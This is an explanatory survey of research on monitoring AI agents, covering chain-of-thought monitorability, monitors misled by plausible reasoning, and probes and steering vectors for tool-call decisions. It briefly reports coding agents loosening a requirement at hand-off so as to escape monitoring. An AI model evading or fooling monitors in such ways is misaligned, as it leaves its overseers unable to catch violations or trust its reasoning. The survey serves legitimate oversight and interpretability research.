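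The paper recommended monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that this opportunity was fragile, and listed four threats. Heavier reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable language, since only the result earns a reward. Developers could grade the reasoning directly, which would teach models to write what graders like. Training that rewards certain final answers could also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New architectures could let models reason at length without writing. The paper asked developers to measure and publish their models' monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing.

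Two studies from around that time were fairly reassuring. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate models' reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Leading models scored well on both, but a good rationalisation would too, because neither score depends on how the model reached its output.

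OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not seem to make reasoning much harder to monitor on average, although monitorability declined somewhat on tasks that models could do with less reasoning. The study also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but this takes more computation.

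### The position in 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was substantially less monitorable than earlier ones. Most of the drop came from shorter or missing reasoning, which left out what the monitor needed. When Astra's reasoning was as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, the gap between them largely closed on several tests, but not on two, including the one with the patient's opinion. A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, but one that also saw the reasoning still did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths.

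OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests showed that the model respected security and safety restrictions better than Sol did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says the results make it important to develop ways to audit more than a model's chain of thought.

The causes are uncertain. According to the system card, OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs a token through the same layers several times. This allows more steps before the model has to write. The safety experts Fortune quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the design further.

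A later study by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better pretraining and some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

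Developers can at least avoid making the written reasoning less reliable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines say that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, should not see its reasoning. If the invoice assistant were rewarded for reasoning that sounded careful, it would learn to write that way whether or not it had checked anything. Developers can easily break this rule by accident. Graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and OpenAI later checked whether this had done damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

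It may also be possible to train monitorability back in. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The quantity they use is mutual information,

$$I(R; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R),$$

which is how much the reasoning $R$ reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output $Y$. If the assistant pays half of all invoices and its reasoning always reveals which, that is worth one bit. If it writes the same bland paragraph every time, it is worth nothing. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. Reasoning written after an inner decision can be just as informative about the output, so the reward does not by itself make the text a cause. In models with undamaged reasoning, though, the training also made the text more relevant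 to the final answer.

Showing a monitor the agent's reasoning can make it miss more violations. Exame describes a simulation in which AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, however, monitors did substantially better when they could read the reasoning. The number of records in the AISI comparison is unknown, and two models from one family may miss the same violations. Perhaps the monitor accepted a plausible justification, as a person might. Until someone explains the result, it seems sensible to have one monitor judge the actions before another reads the reasons for them.

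### When later steps lose the reasoning

Scaffolds often drop old reasoning to save space, so in a long run the reasoning behind an early choice may be gone by the time it is needed. If the user asks at step 60 why the assistant opened invoice 398 at step 3, the model may have only the tool calls to work from. Its answer would then be a guess about its earlier behaviour, much like one an outsider could make.

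Other scaffolds replace old text with a summary. Suppose the assistant wrote at step 3, "398 may not be the latest, check 417 before paying", and the summary shortens this to "latest invoice: 398". The later reasoning could then be perfectly faithful, in that the assistant pays 398 for the reason it gives, that 398 is the latest invoice. The transcript of those steps would still not explain the mistake, which came from the summary. A model also wrote the summary, so it needs the same tests as any other step.

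In Smallville, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own example, the agents had too many memories to use at once, so the language model scored each memory's importance, chose the relevant ones and wrote generalisations about them. People could read the stored sentences, but they couldn't see why the model had chosen some and passed over others.

Hand-offs between agents can have the same effect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent loosened a requirement when it passed a job to another, and both agents then relied on the looser wording. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and planned to resample the agents' continuations, probe their activations and build paired tests.

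Sometimes the reasoning exists but outside investigators cannot see it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. It had no access to Sol's reasoning. Without the text, outside investigators cannot edit or resample the reasoning.

### Which claims need a test

For the failed invoice run, the evidence an investigator needs depends on the claim:

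| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The assistant wrote that the account looked suspicious before it paid | The transcript |
| It had both invoices in front of it when it chose | The exact context at that step |
| It chose 398 because 398 came first | Runs with the list reversed; edits and resampling of the sentence that says so |
| The user's remark that the payment was urgent played no part | Runs without the remark |
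| Nothing improper influenced the payment | No single test, since each covers only the influences someone thought to vary |

A company needs less evidence to stop a payment than to explain one. If the assistant writes that it is paying because of an instruction on a web page, the program should hold the transfer immediately, even though nobody has shown that this reasoning caused the `pay` call. A bookkeeper can clear a false alarm in a few minutes. Reasoning that looks innocent is a much weaker basis for approving a payment, especially if the model could have decided to make it without writing anything.

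## Finding what inside the model settles a single decision

If the assistant can decide on a payment before it writes any reasoning, the transcript may contain no trace of the choice. But the choice still depends on the model's activations. With an open model, an investigator can record these activations, copy them from one run to another and change them.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, did this for one of the simplest decisions an agent makes, whether to call a tool or answer in text. They worked mostly with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on six other models.

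### Two prompts that differ by one word

An agent's prompt may contain hundreds of tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and formatting rules, any of which could affect its decision. To isolate the computation behind that decision, an investigator needs two nearly identical prompts that lead to different decisions. Gong and colleagues found programming requests in which changing one verb changed the decision. When the model had a tool for writing files and was asked to "write" a function, it called the tool. When it was asked to "discuss" the function instead, it answered in text.

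They collected 500 such pairs, with verbs like "build" and "save" in one prompt and "explore" and "review" in the other. They used 300 pairs to look for the mechanism and the other 200 to test what they found. They kept only pairs in which the first prompt led to a call and the second did not, so the results describe clear cases and may not hold for borderline ones.

Qwen3 opens each tool call with a special marker. The researchers switched off the reasoning that the model can write before it answers, so a tool call's first token is the marker. They could then measure the decision by the marker's logit, the score the model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The model calls the tool if the marker scores higher than every other token. This measurement is clean, but it leaves out decisions the model reaches through written reasoning.

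### Copying activations between prompts

To find where the verb affects the decision, Gong and colleagues used activation patching. Let $x^w$ be a "write" prompt, $x^d$ the matching "discuss" prompt, and $h_j(x)$ the residual-stream vector at token $j$ in a chosen layer. They ran the model on the "discuss" prompt, but replaced the vector at one token $q$ with its counterpart from the "write" prompt:

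$$\tilde{h}_j(x^d) = \begin{cases} h_q(x^w) & \text{if } j = q, \\ h_j(x^d) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The remaining layers then ran as usual. If the model now calls the tool, the copied vector contained enough information to change the decision.

The patch had its effect at the verb in early layers but at the last token of the prompt in later layers, so attention heads must have moved the information from the verb to the last token in the layers between. The model predicts its first word of output at that last token. At layer 24 of 36, copying the vector at the last token made the model call the tool on every held-out "discuss" prompt.

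A linear probe would have given a different impression, because at the last token it could tell the two kinds of prompt apart as early as layer 1. But the prompts contain different verbs, so telling them apart does not show that the model has decided anything by then.

### One vector for all the prompts

A patch copies everything the vector contains, including details of the particular programming task. To isolate what the pairs have in common, the researchers averaged the differences over the 300 pairs, using the vector $h$ at the last token in layer 24:

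$$\mu = \frac{1}{300} \sum_{i=1}^{300} \left[ h(x_i^w) - h(x_i^d) \right].$$

If one pair differed by $(4, 1)$ and another by $(4, -1)$, the average would be $(4, 0)$. The second number varies from pair to pair, so it cancels out.

They then steered the model with this vector, adding it on "discuss" prompts and subtracting it on "write" prompts:

$$h(x^d) + \mu, \qquad h(x^w) - \mu.$$

| Intervention | Marker's logit before | Marker's logit after | Share of prompts leading to a call |
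|---|---|---|---|
| Add $\mu$ to "discuss" prompts | 25.11 | 32.50 | 0% before, 100% after |
| Subtract $\mu$ from "write" prompts | 32.28 | 24.80 | 100% before, 0% after |

The original gap between the two kinds of prompt was $32.28 - 25.11 = 7.17$. Gong and colleagues divide each change by this gap, and call the results sufficiency and necessity:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{32.50 - 25.11}{7.17} = \frac{7.39}{7.17} \approx 1.03, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{32.28 - 24.80}{7.17} = \frac{7.48}{7.17} \approx 1.04.$$

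A value of 1 means that the vector closes the whole gap, and here it slightly overshoots in both directions.

Sufficiency and necessity mean less here than they do in logic. Sufficiency means that adding the vector is enough to cause a call on prompts like these. The necessity claim is weaker, because subtracting $\mu$ pushes the activations towards those of a "discuss" prompt. This shows that such a push can prevent a call, but the model might still be able to make a call some other way.

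Any large change to the activations might disrupt the model, so the researchers also tried random vectors of the same length. On a separate set of prompts, a random vector at layer 24 turned 18.7% of text answers into calls, compared with 100% for the fitted vector. Random vectors almost never did this at the neighbouring layers. Disruption may therefore explain a small part of the effect at layer 24, but not most of it.

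The intervention also works at layer 25, where the fitted vector always caused or prevented a call as intended. A vector fitted at layer 23 caused a call on every text prompt but failed to prevent 12% of calls. Layer 24 was the earliest of the four layers compared at which both interventions always worked.

### Other tools and longer runs

Gong and colleagues also tried the vector on web searches, SQL database queries and emails, with 100 new pairs of prompts for each. They kept its direction but adjusted its length for each task. Adding it caused a call on every text prompt, and subtracting it prevented every call. On average, it closed 88% of the logit gap one way and 94% the other, while a random vector changed no decisions. The new prompts still had the same general layout as the programming ones, though, and the two prompts in each pair differed by a single word.

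Conversations from τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, were a harder test. For Qwen3-8B, they contained about 5,400 to 15,700 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. The researchers used decisions the models made during ordinary runs, left the conversations unchanged, and applied each model's own vector at its original length.

| Model | Calls stopped by subtracting the vector | Text replies turned into calls by adding it |
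|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

For Qwen3-8B, a random vector stopped 1.5% of calls and started none, so the fitted vector clearly affects decisions in real runs too, though much less reliably than in the original test. Adding it raised the marker's logit by 19.42 on average, more than twice as much as in the original test, but 30% of the replies remained text. A higher logit changes the decision only if it exceeds every other token's logit.

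Averages can also hide cases where steering backfires. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests by Tan and colleagues in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant share of inputs.

Such a vector is useful as evidence about how the model makes the decision, but it is too unreliable to keep an assistant from making payments. It stopped between 37% and 97% of tool calls, depending on the model, whereas a program that refuses to carry out `pay` calls stops all of them.

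The vector also affected requests with no verb that asks for an action, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". Subtracting it stopped 93.1% of the calls Qwen3-8B would have made on these requests. Subtracting one and a half times the vector stopped all of them, while a random vector stopped 16.2%. The comparison was much less convincing for Qwen3.5-9B, where a random vector stopped 73.8% of calls.

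### Where the tendency to call tools comes from

Gong and colleagues found that the scaffold makes the model inclined to call a tool on almost any task. The signal that distinguishes "write" from "discuss" comes mostly from words like "discuss" suppressing that inclination, rather than from "write" strengthening it.

They showed the first part by removing pieces of the scaffold. Its three pieces were general instructions about the model's role, a description of the tool, and a format template showing how to write a tool call. The table gives the average probability that Qwen3-8B opens with a tool call. Neutral requests used verbs like "handle" and "consider", and analysis requests used verbs like "discuss".

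| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| All three pieces | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| Without the format template | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Without the tool description | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Format template only | 100.0% | 99.5% |

With only the template, the model nearly always opened a call, even when the user asked to discuss something and the prompt described no tool. Adding the tool description made the model more responsive to the user's request. The tendency to open a call also depended on having a task, since the model made no calls in response to empty messages or unrelated questions, even with the full scaffold.

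To study the suppression, the researchers tracked the difference along $\mu$ and found that it grows sharply in layers 20 to 23, with feed-forward blocks contributing 78% of that growth. The researchers then broke the blocks' outputs into features with transcoders, networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features that were more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active on "write" requests. One feature that was more active on analysis requests, in layer 23, is associated with output words like "none", "neither" and "nothing".

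Switching off the five features that seemed to suppress calls most raised the share of analysis requests that led to a call from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off random features from the same layers instead gave 2.5%. This is good evidence that the five features suppress calls. But switching them off closed only about 9% of the gap along $\mu$, so most of the suppression must come from elsewhere.

After layer 24, some attention heads attend more to the format template when the model is about to make a call. Adding $\mu$ to a "discuss" prompt raised three of these heads' contributions to the marker's logit almost to their level on "write" prompts. The template therefore seems to first create the inclination to make a call and then supply the call's form.

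### What a scaffold designer can use

These results are a reason for designers to be careful when shortening prompts. If a scaffold leaves out tool descriptions to save space but keeps the instructions for formatting a call, an agent like Qwen3-8B may call tools when the user only wanted an answer. Some of this effect comes from length, because replacing the tool description with irrelevant text of the same length still held the call probability on analysis requests to 15.5%, compared with 0.4% for the real description.

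The available tools also change how the model responds to a verb. Gong and colleagues combined two requests with two tools and recorded how often Qwen3-8B made a call:

| Request | Tool for writing files | Tool for submitting reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Write" | 100% | 34% |
| "Review" | 4% | 100% |

So adding a tool can change how an agent handles requests that used to be harmless. If the invoice assistant had only the `pay` tool, it might respond to "review the Harlow Paper invoice" by writing a summary. If it also had a tool for approving invoices, it might respond to the same request by approving the invoice. A designer who adds a tool should therefore rerun the old tests in which the request asks only for information.

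Both findings came from changing the prompt and counting calls, which doesn't require access to activations, so they are easy to check on other models. They need checking because the researchers ran these two experiments only on Qwen3-8B.

### A simple vector without a simple circuit

One vector can control the decision, but Gong and colleagues did not find a small circuit that computes it when they searched with two automated methods.

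The first method selected 18 components. Copying their outputs from the "write" run into the "discuss" run restored the whole difference in the model's score, but doing the same with random sets of 18 components restored 98% of it. When the researchers replaced the selected components' outputs in a "write" run, the score fell by only 60% of the difference. Other parts of the network evidently carry much of the same information.

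The second method ranked connections between components and kept the most important ones. A circuit with 1,000 connections restored none of the difference, while one with 100,000 restored 81%. The larger circuit is too large for anyone to read, whereas the quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse transformer had nine connections.

The study therefore explains the decision at a fairly coarse level. It identifies the parts of the prompt that matter, the layers where suppression builds up, and a vector that can reverse the outcome. It does not explain how the model determines from a request that no tool is needed. The seven models are also small by current standards, with 4 to 24 billion parameters, and larger ones may compute the decision differently.

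### Reading the need for a tool from learned features

A company may want a warning before an agent acts, without changing anything inside the model. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) describe a monitor they built for this at the bank Barclays. It predicts whether the agent's next step needs a tool and, if so, how risky the tool's action would be.

They used recorded runs from a function-calling dataset by the chip company NVIDIA and split them into individual steps. For each step, they gave GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B the text up to that point and averaged the activations over its last 32 tokens. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features with few active at once, then turned this average $\bar{h}$ into a list of feature values $z$. The monitor is a linear probe on those features:

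$$z = \phi(W\bar{h} + b), \qquad p(\text{tool needed}) = \sigma(w^\top z + c).$$

Here $\phi$ keeps most features at or near zero, and $\sigma$ turns the probe's score into a probability. The real probe combines features from several layers. In one run about company finances, it gave a probability of 0.88 when the user asked for Tesla's income statement and 0.20 at the next step.

On new steps from the same dataset, the probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. About half the steps needed a tool, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Probes trained directly on the activations were right 81.8% of the time for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because named features give an auditor something to inspect.

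The feature names are not very informative, though. The strongest features for GPT-OSS included ones labelled "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". These features may reflect the subjects that tend to come up when an agent in this dataset needs a tool, rather than a step in deciding to use one.

The second probe, which predicts risk, was right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS. But 876 of the 987 actions were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. The probe did identify 49 of the 69 high-risk actions. For Gemma, several of its strongest features concerned passwords and logins, which makes sense for this task. The risk levels came from keywords in the tools' names.

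To test the features, Tatsat and Shater set the most important ones to zero. For GPT-OSS, removing ten of them changed the first probe's answer on 4 of 10 steps. For Gemma, removing 200 changed it on 1 of 10. This shows which features the probe relies on, but some effect was to be expected because the probe computes its answer from these features. The test did not measure the model's own behaviour. Learning whether the features affect tool calls would require changing them while the model is generating text, which Tatsat and Shater leave to future work.

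The probe was also trained on labels for what each step required, not on what GPT-OSS or Gemma would have done. In a separate test, GPT-OSS failed to make a call at 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. That is close to its result in the main test, where it recognised 74% of the steps that needed a tool. If the probe were reading the model's decision, it should have done much worse on steps where the model made no call. It therefore seems to track what the task needs, which helps catch omissions but does not explain them.

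A probe for the decision itself must be trained on the model's own actions. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains one probe on whether a tool is necessary and another on whether the model calls it. The researchers could predict the model's action from the activations in many layers and reverse it by steering.

On a second benchmark, BFCL, Tatsat and Shater's probe agreed with the correct labels on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. These results are weaker than they look, because the two models' reported error rates imply that about 88% of the steps needed a tool. A rule that always answered "tool needed" would have matched the probe on GPT-OSS and beaten it on Gemma.

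### A good probe can give a poor steering vector

A direction in the activations may be easy to read but have little effect on the model. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, compared the two properties. They instructed five models to begin each turn with a heading naming their next move, such as reasoning, running code or asking the user. They then steered the models at the symbols that introduce the heading.

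In Llama-3.1-70B, a linear probe separated code headings from reasoning headings perfectly. But when the researchers steered the model along the probe's direction, it still made 1.24 tool calls per maths problem, compared with 0.24 when they used an averaged difference vector like $\mu$. A probe only has to find some consistent difference between two groups, and later layers may make little use of that difference. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point about learned features, which can be more strongly associated with a behaviour without having a larger effect on it when changed.

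Chen and colleagues suggest that steering works in their set-up because the required format forces the model to make the decision in a single token. The same may be true of the marker in Qwen3. If so, a scaffold that makes an agent name its type of action first makes it easier for investigators to find where the decision is made. However, the vectors depend on the format. One built from headings removed 64% of tool calls when the model had to write its actions in JSON, a standard data format, but one built from JSON removed only 15.5% when the model used headings.

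Steering Mistral-Small towards fewer tool calls also lowered its accuracy. On maths problems, its calls fell from 1.55 to 0.13 per problem and its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.4%. On questions that required current information, its accuracy fell from 62% to 49%. Steering towards more calls lowered accuracy too, so the models had not simply been using tools too little.

Models may fail to call a tool even when their activations show that one is needed. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes distinguished requests that needed a tool from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. (AUROC is the chance that a random request that needs a tool scores higher than a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.) In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a probe to decide when to steer the model and in which direction. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this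 raised F1, a score that penalises both missed and unnecessary calls, from 0.18 to 0.50, and reduced false alarms from 15% to 5%. The gain is large, but the model is very small and its initial F1 was very low.

### Which tool, and with which arguments

At step 3, the invoice assistant called the right tool, `read_file`, but with the wrong file.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, come a little closer to this kind of error by studying which tool a model selects. They average the activations from two or three example requests for each tool. To switch the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they add a multiple of the difference between the two averages,

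$$d_{a \to b} = \bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a.$$

In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this made the models call the intended tool for 56% to 78% of tool pairs. It never worked between near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`, whose averages are almost parallel.

In the middle of the network, such a vector affects an earlier part of the model's choice, not just the score of the new tool's name. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the vector that directly raises the scores of tool names. At the middle layers where steering had the clearest advantage over raising the name's score, 92% to 100% of the successful switches remained. At the last layer, steering almost stopped working.

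They also found that a separate text model given only the user's request could identify the right tool about as well as the activations could. A monitor built on activations should have to beat that simpler method.

Wu and colleagues tried to steer the value of an argument and failed. They also tested steering on single requests, not on agents in a loop. So neither their vectors nor those of Gong and colleagues could explain why the assistant opened invoice 398 instead of 417.

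An investigator could still apply the procedure to that choice. They would take the exact context from step 3 and make a second version with the two emails reversed. If the assistant opened a different file, the two versions would form a pair, and the investigator would measure the difference in logits at the first token where the file names diverge. They could then use patching to find where in the network the order of the emails affects the choice. With pairs for many other suppliers, they could average the differences in activations and compare the resulting vector with a random one on new cases.

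Investigating the network's internals would be worthwhile mainly if sorting the search results by date did not fix the mistake, or if the company wanted a monitor to detect the same tendency in other tasks.

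## Explaining decisions that form over many steps

Gong and colleagues could isolate the decision to call a tool because they had hundreds of prompt pairs that differed by one word, and because the model decided at a single token. Few decisions in a long agent run are this easy to isolate. A web agent, for example, sees a different page at almost every step, and its prompt also depends on what it did earlier.

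In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried the standard methods on such an agent. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on live websites for up to ten steps per task. At each step, the scaffold gave the model the task, a summary of the page, up to three of its earlier steps and a list of available actions, from which it had to choose one. Over 300 runs, the model took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% were not on the list.

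In one task, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which was not among the options it was given. Clicking "Shop" would have been valid. Many of the errors were similar. When the researchers translated the late layers' activations into words, the activations before an invalid action settled on "Search", "Enter", "Find" or "Explore". The model seems to have chosen actions that would be reasonable on a typical shopping site without checking whether the current site offered them.

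A program could catch every such action by comparing it with the list. It is harder to explain why the model writes them.

### Predicting and correcting the errors

The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether an action would be invalid, and tested them on runs left out of training. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe at layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it scored a random invalid action above a random valid one 80% of the time.

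They then steered the model by adding a vector of length $\alpha$ that points towards the probe's "valid" side. The best results came from layer 17, at the token where the model starts to name the page element:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Invalid actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% |

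The figures for a strength of 40 are consistent with 35 of 41 invalid actions and 9 of 129 valid ones. With so few invalid actions, the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. This setting was also among the best of thirty combinations of position, layer and strength. An action counted as corrected if the new action was on the list, whether or not it helped with the task.

The early prediction and the successful steering also came from different probes. Steering at the end of the prompt corrected at most 41.5% of the errors and spoiled 10.8% of the valid actions. By the time the model starts to name the page element, it has already written a one-sentence thought and chosen between clicking and typing, so a probe there has much more information available. The early probe may partly detect pages on which this model tends to fail, such as shopping sites without a search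 box, rather than a decision the model has already made.

### Looking for the parts responsible

Most searches for circuits assume localisability, meaning that a few components at a few positions produce the behaviour. Aghzal and colleagues tested this by multiplying the output of one feed-forward block at a time by ten, and by adding noise to one attention head at a time. Most of these changes had little effect. Some made valid actions invalid, but the results looked nothing like the model's natural errors, which are well-formed names of things a website might plausibly have. For example, amplifying the block at layer 15 turned one valid element name into a string beginning "VA R-1000000000".

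Changing several components together worked slightly better. The best of several dozen combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the invalid actions and made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid. Tripling the output of the heads in layer 27 as well corrected fewer invalid actions and made 27.6% of the valid ones invalid.

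Scaling whole components up and down is a crude test, so failing to find a small circuit this way doesn't prove that none exists. But the result resembles what Gong and colleagues found for tool calls, where one vector controlled the decision and no small circuit computed it. The steering result suggests that much of the relevant information can be changed along one direction at one token, even if many components contribute to that information.

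The researchers also had trouble identifying which part of the prompt was responsible. For cases where the model wrongly wrote "Search", they added noise to different parts of the prompt. The probability of "Search" was 0.33 with noise in the action list and 0.67 with noise in the task description. So the list matters, but the result doesn't explain why some lists lead the model to invent a search box.

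They also tried to recover the original probability by restoring clean activations. Restoring the residual stream in layer 27 recovered the most, but that is the last layer, and the model predicts the next word directly from its output. Restoring that output will bring the word back regardless of what caused it, so the result adds little evidence about the cause.

The input that determined the model's choice also differed between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the model chose a page element it had used earlier. Adding noise to the action list at those steps didn't change its choice, because it could copy the element's name from its own history. The invoice assistant could likewise get an account number from the invoice or from its notes. An investigator who scrambled only the invoice might wrongly conclude that the assistant had never relied on it.

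### Runs that cannot be matched

Activation patching also assumes a fixed baseline for comparison, which Aghzal and colleagues call stationarity. That assumption fails when every action changes the next page and the history. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by removing the model's chosen valid action from the list and running the model again. The model then produced an invalid action in only 38% of cases and picked another valid one in the rest.

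After that, the runs quickly diverged. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action 28.1% of the time. Their pages had an overlap of 0.52, measured as the share of words on either page that appeared on both.

The 38% is less discouraging than it sounds, because Gong and colleagues also kept only the pairs in which the decision changed. Pairs that differ by one list entry could support a similar experiment at the first step, but researchers would have to check that errors caused by deleting an entry resemble natural errors. Divergence is a more serious obstacle, because by the second step there may be no corresponding token to patch.

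Another assumption, temporal locality, is that a decision is encoded at the moment it becomes visible. The researchers take the early probe as evidence against this, since the signal is present before the output and grows stronger as the model writes. But this only shows a signal forming before the words within one step, not a decision building up since an earlier step.

### Directions that stop meaning the same thing

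A probe trained at one point can also fail at another because the activations have changed. Aghzal and colleagues gave the agent the same tasks but listed the available actions in a numbered list instead of JSON. The probes became much less accurate. The best steering vector corrected 58.1% of the errors, down from 85.4%, and still spoiled 7.0% of the valid actions. The vector's effect evidently depends partly on the format, but some of it carries over.

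They also tried a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features that others had trained for this model. The ten features that differed most between valid and invalid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the errors. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may lack features for things that arise only when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal. This is plausible, but the test was narrow. They examined only the last layer, although the most useful probes were at layers 17 and 18, and they judged each feature by the word it promotes.

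Even without a change of format, a direction can change its meaning during a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. For each question $q$, with true answer $a^+$ and false answer $a^-$, they calculated the margin

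$$\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-),$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, and added up the margins. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the margin is 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it is −3, and the probe now labels the false answer as true.

That kind of reversal happened when the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few wrong answers. Adding such prompts to the probe's training data made the probe robust to this trick, but the margins still reversed during longer conversations, including one that portrayed the model as believing in the spiritual power of chakras. They reversed only for questions related to the conversation and stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

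Replaying a finished script had the same effect as having the model write the conversation itself. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margins swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model is adapting to a role while its stored knowledge stays the same. They also found that the same steering intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

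The experiments covered only a few conversations, most of them deliberately strange, and measured activations after the answer had been given, so they could not show that these representations cause the answers. The representations may shift far less during an office assistant's run. Still, the shifts affected the questions that the conversation was about. If a long email thread led the invoice assistant to accept that a supplier had changed banks, a probe for false statements might stop reacting to the new account number while still working on statements about geography.

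### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have found and altered plans that span many steps, but in a much simpler setting, the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. The network has three layers, and each keeps an internal state from one move to the next, with 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 board.

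For each square, the researchers asked in which direction a box would next leave it, if at all, and from which direction the player would next enter it. They ran thousands of episodes to the end and recorded the answers, then trained small linear probes to predict them from the network's state at earlier moves. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of the routes the network is going to take. The map became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait before moving, as one would expect if it was still planning.

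To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the correct direction to squares at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the network solved the whole level by the long route.

| Route altered | Success with the probe's vectors | Success with random vectors |
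|---|---|---|
| The player's | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are for the third layer, where the vectors worked best.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found strong evidence of a plan in such a network but very little evidence of how the network searched for one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights in a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, and found that individual channels of the state represent directions. A high value in a "right" channel at a square means that a box there will go right. The weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases it, leaving room for another. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

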